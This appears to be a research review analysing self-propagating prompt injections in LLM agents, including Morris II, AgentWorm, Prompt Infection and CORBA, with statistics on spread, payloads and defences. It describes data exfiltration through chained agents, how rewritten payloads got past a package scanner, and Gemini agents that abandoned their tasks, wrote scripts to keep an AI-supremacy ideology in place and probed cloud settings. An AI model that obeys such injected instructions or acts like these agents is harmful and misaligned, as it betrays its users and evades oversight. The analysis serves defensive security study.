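At a temperature of 1, the model makes an average of about one mistake when copying a 150-token prompt, so most copies contain at least one. At 0.5, it makes one mistake in about 147 copies. The expected number of mistakes is roughly $n e^{-5/T}$, where $n$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $T$ is the temperature, so it grows in proportion to length but much faster with temperature.

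Shorter text is still more likely to be copied intact, which is one advantage of copying by reference. Under the same assumptions and at a temperature of 1, a 300-token prompt would come out intact 13% of the time and a 20-token link 87%. Increasing the lead from 5 to 7.3 logits would raise the success rate for 150 tokens from 37% to 90%. The high copying rates in the Morris II experiment are therefore compatible with random sampling, even at a temperature of 1.

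Top-p sampling with *p* set to 0.95 makes every copy verbatim, because the correct token's probability of 0.9933 already exceeds that threshold and the software drops the rival. At a temperature of 1, a single rival survives this cut only where the correct token leads by less than about 2.9 logits. The 37% figure therefore applies only to sampling from the full distribution.

### What the example leaves out

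In practice, leads vary from token to token. Suppose 149 tokens lead by 10 logits and one leads by only half a logit. The average lead is almost twice as large as when every token leads by 5, but at a temperature of 0.5 the whole copy succeeds only 73% of the time, compared with 99%. One weak position can thus matter more than all the others combined. This is closer to what Zhang, Gao and colleagues found, where copying errors came at near-ties.

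The correct token may also have a lower logit than a competing token. If the gap is half a logit, the model picks the correct token 38% of the time at a temperature of 1, 27% at 0.5, and never if the software always takes the top token. Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but this helps copying only where the model already favours the correct token. A test without sampling can therefore miss text that a model sometimes reproduces. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) criticises tests of training-data leakage on similar grounds, since a real user may send the same query several times.

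The correct token also has more than one rival. If 50,000 other tokens each trailed it by 15 logits, each would be extremely unlikely, but together they would be more than twice as likely as the one rival at 5 logits. Adding them to the example reduces the success rate at a temperature of 1 from 37% to about 4%. Top-p sampling is largely meant to cut off this long tail of unlikely tokens, so an application that uses it may copy prompts more faithfully.

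Finally, the example ignores copies that contain mistakes but still work. If the model resumes copying correctly after a mistake, with the same lead as before, 73% of copies contain at most one mistake and 92% contain at most two. A changed adjective may make no difference, but stopping too early could remove the instruction to copy.

### The choice to comply

The product gives the probability of a correct copy once copying has begun. Before that, the model has to start. Ana's assistant first writes a normal answer to Ben, then either continues with the attacker's text or ends the draft. An AgentWorm target reasons about the message it has received, then either edits its configuration file or declines. The full probability of a verbatim copy is

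$$P(\text{comply}) \times P(\text{copy} \mid \text{comply}).$$

Sampling affects copying and compliance differently, because copying carries a small risk of error at each of many tokens, while compliance may depend on one choice with fairly even odds. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of complying at a temperature of 1, and that this depends on a single token with one alternative. With the copying accuracy from the example above, the model would produce a verbatim copy in 22% of runs. At a temperature of 0.5, nearly all the copying errors disappear, but the chance of compliance rises only to 69%, so about three runs in ten still produce no copy.

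If the model started with a 40% chance of complying, the lower temperature would reduce it to 31%. Copies would then be more accurate but less common. In practice, the choice seldom depends on a single token. A model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before acting, and each sampled token can make it more or less likely to comply.

An early difference also has larger consequences in an agent than in a chatbot. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the outer loop, the software turns the finished output into an action, and the action's result becomes part of the next input. If an AgentWorm target asks a question instead of editing the file, the infected agent replies with further persuasion, and the exchange continues differently than if the target had complied immediately.

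When a model refuses to comply, its output contains none of the prompt, but when it makes a copying error, the output still contains most of it. The Morris II test scores both as 0, so its success rate cannot show which kind of failure was more common. Counting near-copies separately would show this.

### The other text in the context window

Every logit depends on everything in the context window. If Cara writes to Ana instead of Ben, the search retrieves different emails and the model computes different probabilities, even with the same prompt in the mailbox and the same seed. If the search doesn't retrieve the attacker's email, the model cannot copy the prompt at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal stress that running an agent again with different retrieved documents does not repeat the same experiment.

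Chance and context can produce the same average copying rate. A prompt that is copied in half of all drafts may have an even chance in every mailbox, or it may always be copied in half of the mailboxes and never in the others. If the chance is even everywhere, a prompt that isn't copied in one draft may be copied in the next draft from the same mailbox. If copying depends on the mailbox, a prompt that fails there once will keep failing until the mailbox's contents or the user's request changes.

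To separate the effect of random sampling from that of context, a researcher could save the complete context window and run the model on it many times, then keep the prompt fixed and change the surrounding emails. Cohen and colleagues' main test combines both kinds of variation, because its drafts come from the mail of 20 different employees. Zhang and colleagues reset the environment before each trial, but each agent's sampled messages go into the other's context window, so two trials that start identically soon have different inputs.

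### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at a temperature of zero. Software usually handles this setting by always taking the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Without a random draw, the same input should give the same output, but it often doesn't because the logits vary slightly between runs.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors do thousands of additions in parallel, which may finish in any order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this is not the main cause of differences between runs, though many people blame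 it. On the same processor, the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

A server processes requests together in batches, whose size varies between runs depending on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Ana's draft can therefore change because other people are using the same service, even though none of their text reaches her assistant.

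Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement.

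Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes the chosen token in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and programming problems. It changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only the steps before the two versions first diverged. After that point, the model is continuing a different text, so further differences are poor evidence of batching's effect.

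Batching mostly changes which token a model chooses when the top two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices in a test of a small Qwen model, and in all 62 the top two tokens were less than 0.05 logits apart. Less precise number formats led to more changes. On one type of processor, batching changed no choices in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in 16-bit float16, and 320 in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. Even in bfloat16, it altered the gap between the top two tokens by no more than 0.375 logits in 99.9% of cases.

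A lead of 5 logits is far larger than that, so the 150-token prompt in the example would be copied verbatim every time. The rates from Chu and colleagues shouldn't be applied to each of its tokens, because they come from models solving problems, where several continuations are often about equally good. When a model copies a passage, there is usually one obvious next token. Applying the rates anyway would wrongly suggest that batching changes between 36% and 86% of copies.

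Variation at temperature zero is more likely to affect whether the model complies. If starting the copy and ending the draft have nearly equal scores, server load could determine which one happens. Server load could also change the wording of the normal answer to Ben, which then becomes part of the context for the copy. Neither the Morris II nor the AgentWorm experiment isolates this effect, so its importance for self-propagating prompts can only be inferred.

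A test that uses only one input length could easily miss the effect of batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model when the input was 512 tokens long, but changed the scores at more than half of the steps when the input was 384 tokens long and the batch contained 8 or 16 requests.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same small changes occur at higher temperatures, because they alter the probabilities as well as the top choice. The effect is minor when the model strongly favors copying. If batching reduced the correct token's lead of 5 logits by 0.375, the chance of an error at that token would rise from 0.67% to 0.97% at a temperature of 1.

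Making the output fully repeatable would help researchers and investigators reproduce an infection, but would not prevent one. A model that tends to follow the prompt would then follow it every time.

### Do repeated attempts have independent chances?

If an infection fails by chance, trying again should help. If each of three independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^3$. AgentWorm provides a rough test, because Zhang and colleagues report each model's success rate after the first attempt and after all attempts.

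If attempts were independent, DeepSeek-V3.2's first-attempt rate of 0.54 would rise to 0.90 after three attempts, and GLM-5's rate of 0.48 would rise to 0.86. The final rates were only 0.78 and 0.56. Further attempts succeeded in about half of the trials that had failed at first with DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only 15% of those with GLM-5.

The number of attempts is unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe up to three attempts per trial in their account of the experiment, but in their results they describe up to three retries after the first attempt, for a total of four. Four independent attempts would give 0.96 and 0.93, which would widen the gap further.

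Part of the gap comes from the experiment's rules. The infected agent tries again only if the prompt has not reached the target's configuration file. A failure at a later stage ends the trial.

A rough calculation can allow for this. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the prompt reached the file in 92% of trials, and 85% of those trials succeeded completely. If that 85% also holds for first attempts, a first-attempt success rate of 0.54 means that the prompt reached the file on about 64% of first attempts. Three independent attempts would raise this to 95%, for a success rate of 0.81 (85% of 95%). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for each model.

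| Model | First attempt | All attempts | Three independent attempts | Same, with the retry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With this correction, independent attempts come close to the results for Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and fairly close for Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super still fall short by more than 0.2.

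Fixed differences between trials could explain the remainder. If half of the targets always complied and the other half never did, the success rate would stay at 50% no matter how many attempts were made. Each model's rate pools nine combinations of route and payload. GLM-5's final success rate was 0.90 when the infected agent recommended a skill, but 0.39 when it sent a link or pasted the instructions.

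Suppose every successful skill infection of GLM-5 happened on the first attempt. The other two routes must then have had a first-attempt rate of about 0.27 for the overall rate to be 0.48. Three independent attempts on those routes would give 0.61, and the prediction for all three routes together would fall from 0.86 to 0.71. That is still above 0.56, but success also varied by payload, with final rates from 0.16 to 0.62 for pasted instructions. Without first-attempt rates for each combination of route and payload, we can't tell how much of the gap pooling explains. Pooling the five models would add to the problem, because they also differ in how readily they comply.

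The attempts are not exact repetitions either, because the infected agent can reword its request after a failure. All five final rates are lower than would be expected if the attempts were independent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction can wear down a model's safeguards, but if earlier attempts had that effect, later ones should succeed more often than the first, and the final rates should tend to be higher than expected. These figures show no sign of an effect between attempts, though pooling could hide one, and persuasion may still work within a single conversation.

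It is also unclear whether the retries mainly overcome refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3.2's low first-attempt rate to safety filters when they discuss the retries, but elsewhere they attribute most of its failures to mechanical problems in parsing, the step in which the software reads the model's text as an action. A model that tries to edit the file but writes a malformed command has not refused, and a second attempt can succeed just because the new command happens to be well formed.

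## What does the payload do, and does spread depend on it?

A model that copies the prompt perfectly may still carry out the payload badly or not at all. How much can go wrong depends on what the payload requires. Some payloads need only the ability to write, some need tools, and some make the agent fetch further instructions from an outside server.

### What payloads need from the host

A text-only payload adds something to a message the model is already writing, so any assistant that drafts emails can carry it out. Cohen and colleagues' attacker may aim to spam people with advertising, propaganda, disinformation or phishing links, or to embarrass them by exposing their private details or making their emails offensive. The three extra payloads in the detector tests cover both aims. One ends each email with an invitation to book a meeting through a fixed link, another adds a few sentences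 praising Walmart, and the third makes the assistant write like a cowboy. Cohen and colleagues measured how well their detector caught these prompts, but not how often the model carried out the payloads.

The link and the advertisement are the same in every email, so they don't depend on the contents of Ana's mailbox. The quality of a list of private details depends on which emails the search retrieves.

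Two of the AgentWorm payloads need a shell, the tool through which an agent runs commands on its computer. The reconnaissance payload collects the machine's name, network addresses, running processes and environment variables, which are settings that sometimes include passwords. Zhang and colleagues checked for a file on the host's own disk, so their test doesn't show that an attacker would have received the information. The resource-exhaustion payload sends no data out, but harms the owner by using up processor time, memory and paid calls to the language model.

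The third AgentWorm payload tells the agent to fetch instructions from the attacker's address and follow them. The attacker can change these instructions at any time without reinfecting the agent, so one payload can serve many purposes. The payload still can't make the agent do anything its tools and permissions don't allow.

### Who receives the stolen data?

In Morris II, Ana's private details go to Ben because her mail program sets the address. An instruction to send them to the attacker would at most change the wording of the draft. The attacker would see such details only by corresponding with an infected user, for instance by writing to Ana again and getting a reply that her assistant drafted with the prompt in its context window.

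An agent that can send data removes this limit. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a group of agents that worked on a user's request in sequence. The first agent reads a document containing the prompt and passes the prompt on. An agent with database access adds private records to it, and an agent that can write code then produces a program that sends the records to the attacker. No single agent needs all three abilities, because the prompt carries the data from one to the next.

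Zha and Wang demonstrated a simpler version, in which an infected agent read its own standing instructions and workspace files and sent them out through a messaging channel. They also had an infected agent with few permissions pass the prompt to one that could run shell commands, and the second agent then did what the attacker wanted. They report no success rates for either payload.

Replication can interfere with a complicated payload. Lee and Tiwari compared their prompt with one that did not replicate and only told the first agent what to say to the second. When every agent could read the full message history, the replicating prompt was usually better at spreading scams, malicious links and false content. It was also better at stealing data when there were three agents. With more agents, the non-replicating prompt was better at stealing data, by about 8% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest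 that having to reproduce the prompt made an already difficult task harder. But when agents could read only part of the history, the non-replicating prompt often failed to spread past the second agent, so it was of little use for data theft that required three agents.

### How accurate is the Morris II payload?

Cohen and colleagues count the payload as successful if the draft contains even one private item from the other emails, so the success rate can be high even when the list of extracted items is poor. To measure the list's quality, they changed the prompt to ask only for email addresses and had Gemini 1.5 Flash expand 1,000 drafts. They then compared the addresses in its output with those in the retrieved emails.

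Their main measure, the F1 score, combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*P* is the share of the addresses listed by the model that appear in the emails, and *R* is the share of the addresses in the emails that the model listed. (The paper swaps their usual names, precision and recall, but this doesn't affect F1.) F1 fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the context window to 0.58 with 100. The error rate, which is the share of listed addresses that do not appear in the emails, rose from 0.26 to 0.37.

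Since the error rate is 1 − *P*, these figures give a rough value for *R*. It falls from about 82% to 54%, so with 100 emails the model missed nearly half of the addresses. The decline therefore comes more from missed addresses than from invented ones. The prompt may explain some of the missed addresses, because its original version asks for no more than 20 items. If the modified version kept that limit, the model could not have listed every address in a large set of emails.

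A common error was to build a full address from a person's name in an old thread. Some of these guesses may have been real, since companies often form addresses from names, but the test counted them as wrong. The errors matter little to an attacker who wants to embarrass Ana, since one genuine secret is enough, but an attacker who wanted a list of new targets would waste about a third of the messages.

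### Does AgentWorm's success depend on its payload?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that spread does not depend on the payload. Across all models and routes, the success rate was 0.69 for reconnaissance, 0.62 for resource exhaustion and 0.57 for fetched instructions. They say these rates confirm "strict payload independence" and that success relies entirely on the route.

The figures contradict this. The highest and lowest rates, each from 750 trials, differ by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.17, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap was wider when the infected agent pasted its instructions directly into the chat, from 0.62 for reconnaissance to 0.44 for fetched instructions. The route does matter more than the payload, since the rates for the three routes range from 0.51 to 0.82.

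Pooling the models also hides differences between them. The table gives each model's success rate, averaged over the three routes and based on 150 trials per model.

| Model | Reconnaissance | Resource exhaustion | Fetched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
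| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Fetched instructions were the most successful payload on Minimax-M2.5 and the least successful on the other four models. An attacker who knew the targets' model would have good reason to choose a payload to suit it.

However, these rates can't show whether the payload affects spread, because a trial counts as a failure if the payload doesn't run, even if the prompt spreads. For Minimax-M2.5, Zhang and colleagues also report each stage separately. When the prompt arrived through a web link, the resource-exhaustion payload ran in 54% of trials and the instruction-fetching payload in 94%. The agent passed the prompt on in 78% of trials with the first and 96% with the second, a much smaller difference. On the other two routes, it passed the prompt on in at least 96% of trials with every payload.

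The payload can reduce spread because the harmful command and the copying instruction usually reach the target together. If the model treats the command as suspicious, it may refuse to store any of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the resource-exhaustion command triggered more refusals than the other two.

A software filter can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed agent program that scans add-on packages before installing them. The scanner rejected the original payloads every time, so the copying instructions in those packages never reached the agent. After they rewrote the payloads, all three passed. The scanner had flagged only the payloads, not the copying instructions, which are ordinary sentences.

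### Spread without the payload

An asymptomatic carrier is a host that passes the prompt on without running its payload. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi-K2.5 ran the payload in 48% of trials and passed the prompt on in 55%. It did both in 40%, so it was an asymptomatic carrier in the other 15%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model storing the prompt but later refusing to run the commands in it.

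The same subtraction gives 7% to 11% for the other four models, but these figures are less certain because the published rates for those models are consistent with each other only if about 4% of trials passed the prompt on after failing the check on the configuration file. On Hermes Agent, 13 of 60 trials produced an asymptomatic carrier. The payload there often could not run, because the program loads a package's full text only when a conversation needs it.

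A host may also be asymptomatic only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each. The prompt was still in every configuration file afterward, but the payload ran on only 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. A payload that fails to run by chance will probably run at the next start or the one after, but if a filter blocks it, the host stays asymptomatic until the owner loosens the filter or the attacker finds a payload that gets through.

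The clearest evidence comes from a test of OpenClaw's own security settings. Zhang and colleagues either turned off the shell or restricted it to six read-only commands. They pooled the results from both settings, 180 trials across four models, and compared them with the same models' results from the main experiment.

| Stage | Normal settings | Shell commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stored in the configuration file | 0.79 | 0.75 |
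| Payload run | 0.71 | 0 |
| Prompt passed on | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0 |

Blocking commands stopped every payload, but spread fell only from 0.76 to 0.70, a drop small enough to be chance. The agent could still post the prompt in a chat, and it could still store the prompt because OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool. The sandbox setting did stop the spread. It keeps the agent's changes away from its real configuration file.

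The last row of the table is misleading on its own. The overall rate is zero because one of its three conditions is never met, but about 126 of the 180 agents were sending the prompt to others. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would also miss this spread.

The zero also does not apply to every possible payload. Zhang and colleagues first describe the fetched-instructions payload as one that avoids the shell and so gets past any block on it, but in this test it used a shell command to fetch the instructions, and the block stopped it. A version that used the agent's web-reading tool might have run. A text-only payload would not need the shell either, so a host that seems harmless under this setting could still put a phishing link in its messages.

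Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, separate carrying from harm in a mathematical model of an image that spreads between chatting agents. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image and *α* is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round, then the share that both carry it and behave harmfully is

$$p = \alpha c.$$

Gu and colleagues' equation for the growth of *c* includes the chances of transmission and recovery, but not *α*. If *α* were zero, the image would spread just as fast, but no agent would do anything harmful. Because Gu and colleagues call an agent infected only if it also behaves harmfully, their infection rate would be zero.

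This result depends on the assumption that carrying and harm are independent. That assumption nearly holds in the test with shell commands blocked. It fails when a suspicious command makes the target reject the whole prompt, and would also fail if the payload disabled its host or alerted the owner.

### When copying is the harm

A prompt can also do harm without a payload, because an agent that keeps repeating a message is not doing its work. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an attack against groups of cooperating agents. Each affected agent keeps sending the same instruction to itself and its neighbours. The instruction looks harmless, so training models to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it. The survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also treats this loss of service as a threat beyond the execution of malicious instructions.

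Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in two open-source agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four models from OpenAI and Google. In groups of ten agents that could all read each other's messages, the attack blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents. A simpler prompt, which told agents to repeat their last action many times and ask others to do the same, blocked between 31% and 64%. The simpler prompt sometimes blocked more agents. With five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, it blocked 74%, compared with 22% for the new attack.

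The new attack had a clearer advantage when each agent could talk only to certain others, as in a chain or a tree. In those arrangements, it blocked 57% to 98% of agents, while the simpler prompt blocked 32% to 82%. Zhou and colleagues measured how many agents stopped working and how quickly, but not how much computing the attack wasted.

Copying does less damage in an email assistant, where the model writes one draft and stops. The prompt makes each draft longer and slightly more expensive. It also takes up one of the limited places for retrieved emails, so if several of Ana's correspondents are infected, their copies could push out messages the assistant needs. A silent host can also become harmful later. If its payload fetches instructions from a page, the attacker can leave that page harmless while the prompt spreads and then change it.

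### The cost of a visible payload

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a person can see both the Morris II prompt and its payload. An attacker may be able to hide the prompt with invisible characters, but the list of private details has to be readable to embarrass anyone. If Ana notices it, she can stop the spread from her mailbox by deleting the draft and the original email, so a prompt that does more obvious harm is likely to reach fewer hosts.

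Text-only payloads vary greatly in how noticeable they are. Anyone would notice a business email written in the voice of a cowboy, but a link for booking a meeting looks normal. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which a prompt invisible to readers copies itself into new documents. The prompt could also alter the figures in a financial report. Readers would see the altered figures but have no obvious reason to suspect them.

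Lee and Tiwari hide the prompt by having the last agent leave it out of the final answer, so the user sees a malicious link but not the instructions that produced it. This makes the link more convincing, but the answer no longer contains a copy that could infect anyone else's agent.

AgentWorm's payloads run when the agent starts, away from the chat, and Zhang and colleagues worded them to look like routine maintenance. A reconnaissance payload would be easy to miss, while one that exhausts resources may noticeably slow the computer or lead to an unexpected bill. The messages that spread the prompt remain visible in the chat, even if a host's payload never runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real channel might notice these messages and step in, but they did not measure how often.

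## How do email, chat and messages between agents carry the prompt?

A copy of the prompt in a host's output can infect another agent only after it enters that agent's context window. The route determines who chooses the recipient, whether the next agent reads the text automatically, and where a person could stop it.

| Route | Who picks the recipient | Does the next agent read it automatically? | Where a person could step in |
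|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | The user, while the mail program fills in the address | No. The program stores the email, but the model reads it only if a search returns it | Before sending the draft, or by deleting the stored email |
| Team of agents in a fixed order | The developer who arranged the agents | Yes | At the final answer, or by checking the messages between agents |
| Direct messages between agents | The sending agent | Yes | By checking the messages between agents |
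| Group chat | Nobody. A post reaches every agent in the channel | Usually | Anyone in the channel can see the post and object |
| Public forum | Nobody. The site's ranking influences who sees a post | Only if the post is among those the agent reads | Moderators can delete the post |

### How often does a search find the email?

The attacker's email can stay in Ana's mailbox indefinitely, but it spreads only after a search puts it in her assistant's context window. The search picks the stored emails most similar to her request, so the attacker needs one that covers the subjects she usually writes about.

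Cohen and colleagues tested this with five emails that each opened with a different harmless 63-word paragraph, followed by the same instructions. One opened with Wikipedia's paragraph about Enron, and another with general greetings and thanks for the recipient's efforts. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included the email with the Wikipedia paragraph 77.1% of the time and the one with the greetings 19.5% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can target an organisation more easily by naming it in the email.

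If a search returns 70% of a mailbox, the average email has a 70% chance of being included. The best opening therefore did only slightly better than an average email, and the greetings did much worse. A likely reason is that the software computes one vector for the whole email, and the instructions are longer than the opening and don't resemble ordinary business messages.

The embedding algorithm, which turns each email into a vector, made a similar difference. When the attacker's email used the Wikipedia opening and the search returned 60% of the mailbox, Google's algorithm included that email 57.1% of the time. Three versions of GTE, a family of openly available algorithms, included it 34.7%, 34.0% and 19.9% of the time, and the smallest version had the lowest rate. All four rates are below the 60% expected for an average email. The attacker doesn't choose the algorithm and may not know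 which one Ana's software uses. A developer could choose one that rarely finds such emails, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether the algorithms with low rates were also worse at finding the emails Ana needs.

In the main experiment, the software put 20 emails in the context window. When the assistant replied to a message or expanded a draft, all three steps succeeded for about one generated email in five: the search found the attacker's email, the model copied the prompt, and the model added private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the subject lines, which didn't mention Enron and so matched the Wikipedia paragraph poorly.

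By one estimate, the worm should reach a new client with every five emails a user sends or receives. This assumes that the user sends every draft unchanged, that each recipient has the same kind of assistant, and that no recipient is already infected. The last assumption fails when people email the same contacts repeatedly, since five emails from Ana to Ben can infect at most one new client.

The rate also depends on the size of the mailbox. Each search chose from about 100 emails, so a search that returned 20 retrieved a fifth of them. In a mailbox of 10,000, the average email would appear in one such search out of 500. An attacker's email retrieved no more often than average would spread about a hundred times more slowly than in the experiment. One that closely matched Ana's daily work would spread faster, but Cohen and colleagues did not test mailboxes of that size.

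### Stopping the prompt in the mailbox

Even if Ana doesn't check her drafts, the software could keep the first email out of the database. Cohen and colleagues suggest storing only messages from a list of known senders, or only messages the user has sent or answered. Either rule would give the assistant less material to work from.

These rules would work better against the first email than against later copies. The attacker is probably a stranger to Ana, but Ana is probably on Ben's list, so his program would store the copy she sends him. The second rule also fails if Ana answers the attacker's email, and Cohen and colleagues expect the two might exchange several messages before the prompt spreads.

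Another option is to flag unusually long emails, but Cohen and colleagues point out that many legitimate emails are long and that an attacker could shorten the prompt. They also consider having a second language model check each message, but this would add cost and delay.

### Agents that pass work to each other

A prompt can spread through a team of agents without an address book and often without a search. In the applications that Lee and Tiwari built for their 2024 study, one agent read a document and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. The developer had fixed the order in advance, so each agent's output went straight to the next, and the user saw only the final answer.

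Lee and Tiwari's prompt carried stolen records in a data field, which Morris II lacks. Infected agents could also list their tools in that field, which would let an attacker with no inside knowledge of a system learn how it is built.

Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user requests involving emails, PDF files and web pages, and combined them with three kinds of attack to make 360 test cases. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. When all agents could read the full message history, the self-replicating prompt had a 13.92% higher success rate than the non-replicating one on GPT-4o. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its success rate was 209% higher, or about three times as high. These averages cover scams, malicious links and false content, but not data theft.

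Restricting each agent to part of the message history reduced the success of the self-replicating prompt by about 20%. When agents see the full history, they can still read the prompt in earlier messages even if another agent ignored it. With a partial history, one agent that fails to copy the prompt ends the spread. A developer can therefore slow an infection by limiting what agents see of each other's messages, although this may also hide information they need.

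GPT-4o was infected more often than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of why self-replicating attacks failed, GPT-4o ignored 66% of attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%. These are probably shares of the failed attacks, not of all attacks, so they don't necessarily contradict GPT-4o's higher infection rate. If so, attacks on GPT-4o usually failed because it ignored the prompt, while GPT-3.5 Turbo more often tried to follow it and made mistakes.

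### Do agents need to know who is speaking?

An agent that works with other agents may treat their messages as if the user had written them. Lee and Tiwari tried to prevent this by putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. On its own, this label reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%.

Labels worked much better when combined with other measures. Adding an instruction never to change the user's request cut the success rate to 3%, and adding special symbols that separate agents' text from the user's cut it to zero. The symbols alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari rewrote the prompt to get round them. An attacker who designs a prompt for the combination may therefore get past it too.

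A more recent test suggests that changing a system's structure can also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four architectural defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. These rates count all successful injections, whether or not the prompt copied itself.

### Received messages may have to be found again

Some agents don't show the model every message they have received. Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent stored its conversations as memories, and the software gave the model only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The researchers infected the first agent by overwriting its standing instructions, and the prompt could then spread only through conversation.

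A language model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns because other memories displaced it. Lee and Tiwari then added a sentence that raised the average to 10, and the prompt reached every agent in 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

In both the town and the mailbox, a copy that reaches a new agent must still be selected for the context window. In the town, a language model helped select the text, so the prompt could influence the choice. The mail program in the Morris II experiment selects emails by comparing vectors and doesn't follow instructions in the emails, so an attacker can only write something that resembles the victim's mail.

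The prompt took more than twice as long to spread through the largest town as through the smallest. Lee and Tiwari still describe the spread as more efficient in larger towns, because the number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents. One would expect this slower growth whenever new hosts can infect others.

### Direct messages between newer models

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on newer models would spread an idea through direct messages. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes agents that adopt it to pass it on. The agents mostly retell the idea in their own words, so these are functional copies at best.

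In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six coding agents shared a list of programming tasks, a set of files and a tool for messaging one another. One agent had instructions to promote an ideology. It could only send messages, but it chose whom to write to and what to write. To find effective instructions, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite a pool of candidates based on how well each had spread.

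Each agent ran for 30 turns and then recorded its current concerns in a memory file. A language model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a score of 3, for clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as an infection. This measures whether an agent adopted the ideology but doesn't prove that the agent passed it on.

Whether an idea spread depended on the idea itself and the model. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. In one run on Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent that cared about whales persuaded its colleagues to write software for interpreting whale calls. An agent that was initially uninfected then sent project material to others.

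In the run with the most serious consequences, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the supremacy ideology in place. One also sent a request to the service that holds the cloud machine's settings, which happened in only 1 of 20 trials. The run shows that messages alone can redirect a whole team of agents, though nobody outside the experiment was harmed.

Infections were much rarer when the first agent could write to only one colleague, who had to pass the idea on to the rest. The messages usually failed at this second step. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent sender rather than from new hosts passing the idea on, which a worm depends on.

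### Would a warning be enough?

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to the agents' standing instructions made the agents almost completely immune. Zhang and colleagues had less success with warnings against AgentWorm. They tested three warnings, taken from advice that OpenClaw users had published, on four models. When the infected agent pasted its instructions into the chat, the attack's success rate was 0.59 without a warning, 0.55 with general advice to be careful, 0.40 with a rule to treat other people's messages as data, and 0.35 with a further rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request.

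Each of the last three rates comes from only 20 trials, so the exact effect of each warning is uncertain, but even the strictest clearly didn't provide full immunity. One possible explanation is that an agent can easily recognise a colleague's sudden support for AI supremacy as what it was warned about, whereas AgentWorm's message looks like routine setup. The studies also used different models, so they can't show how much the type of message matters.

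### Persuasion in a group chat

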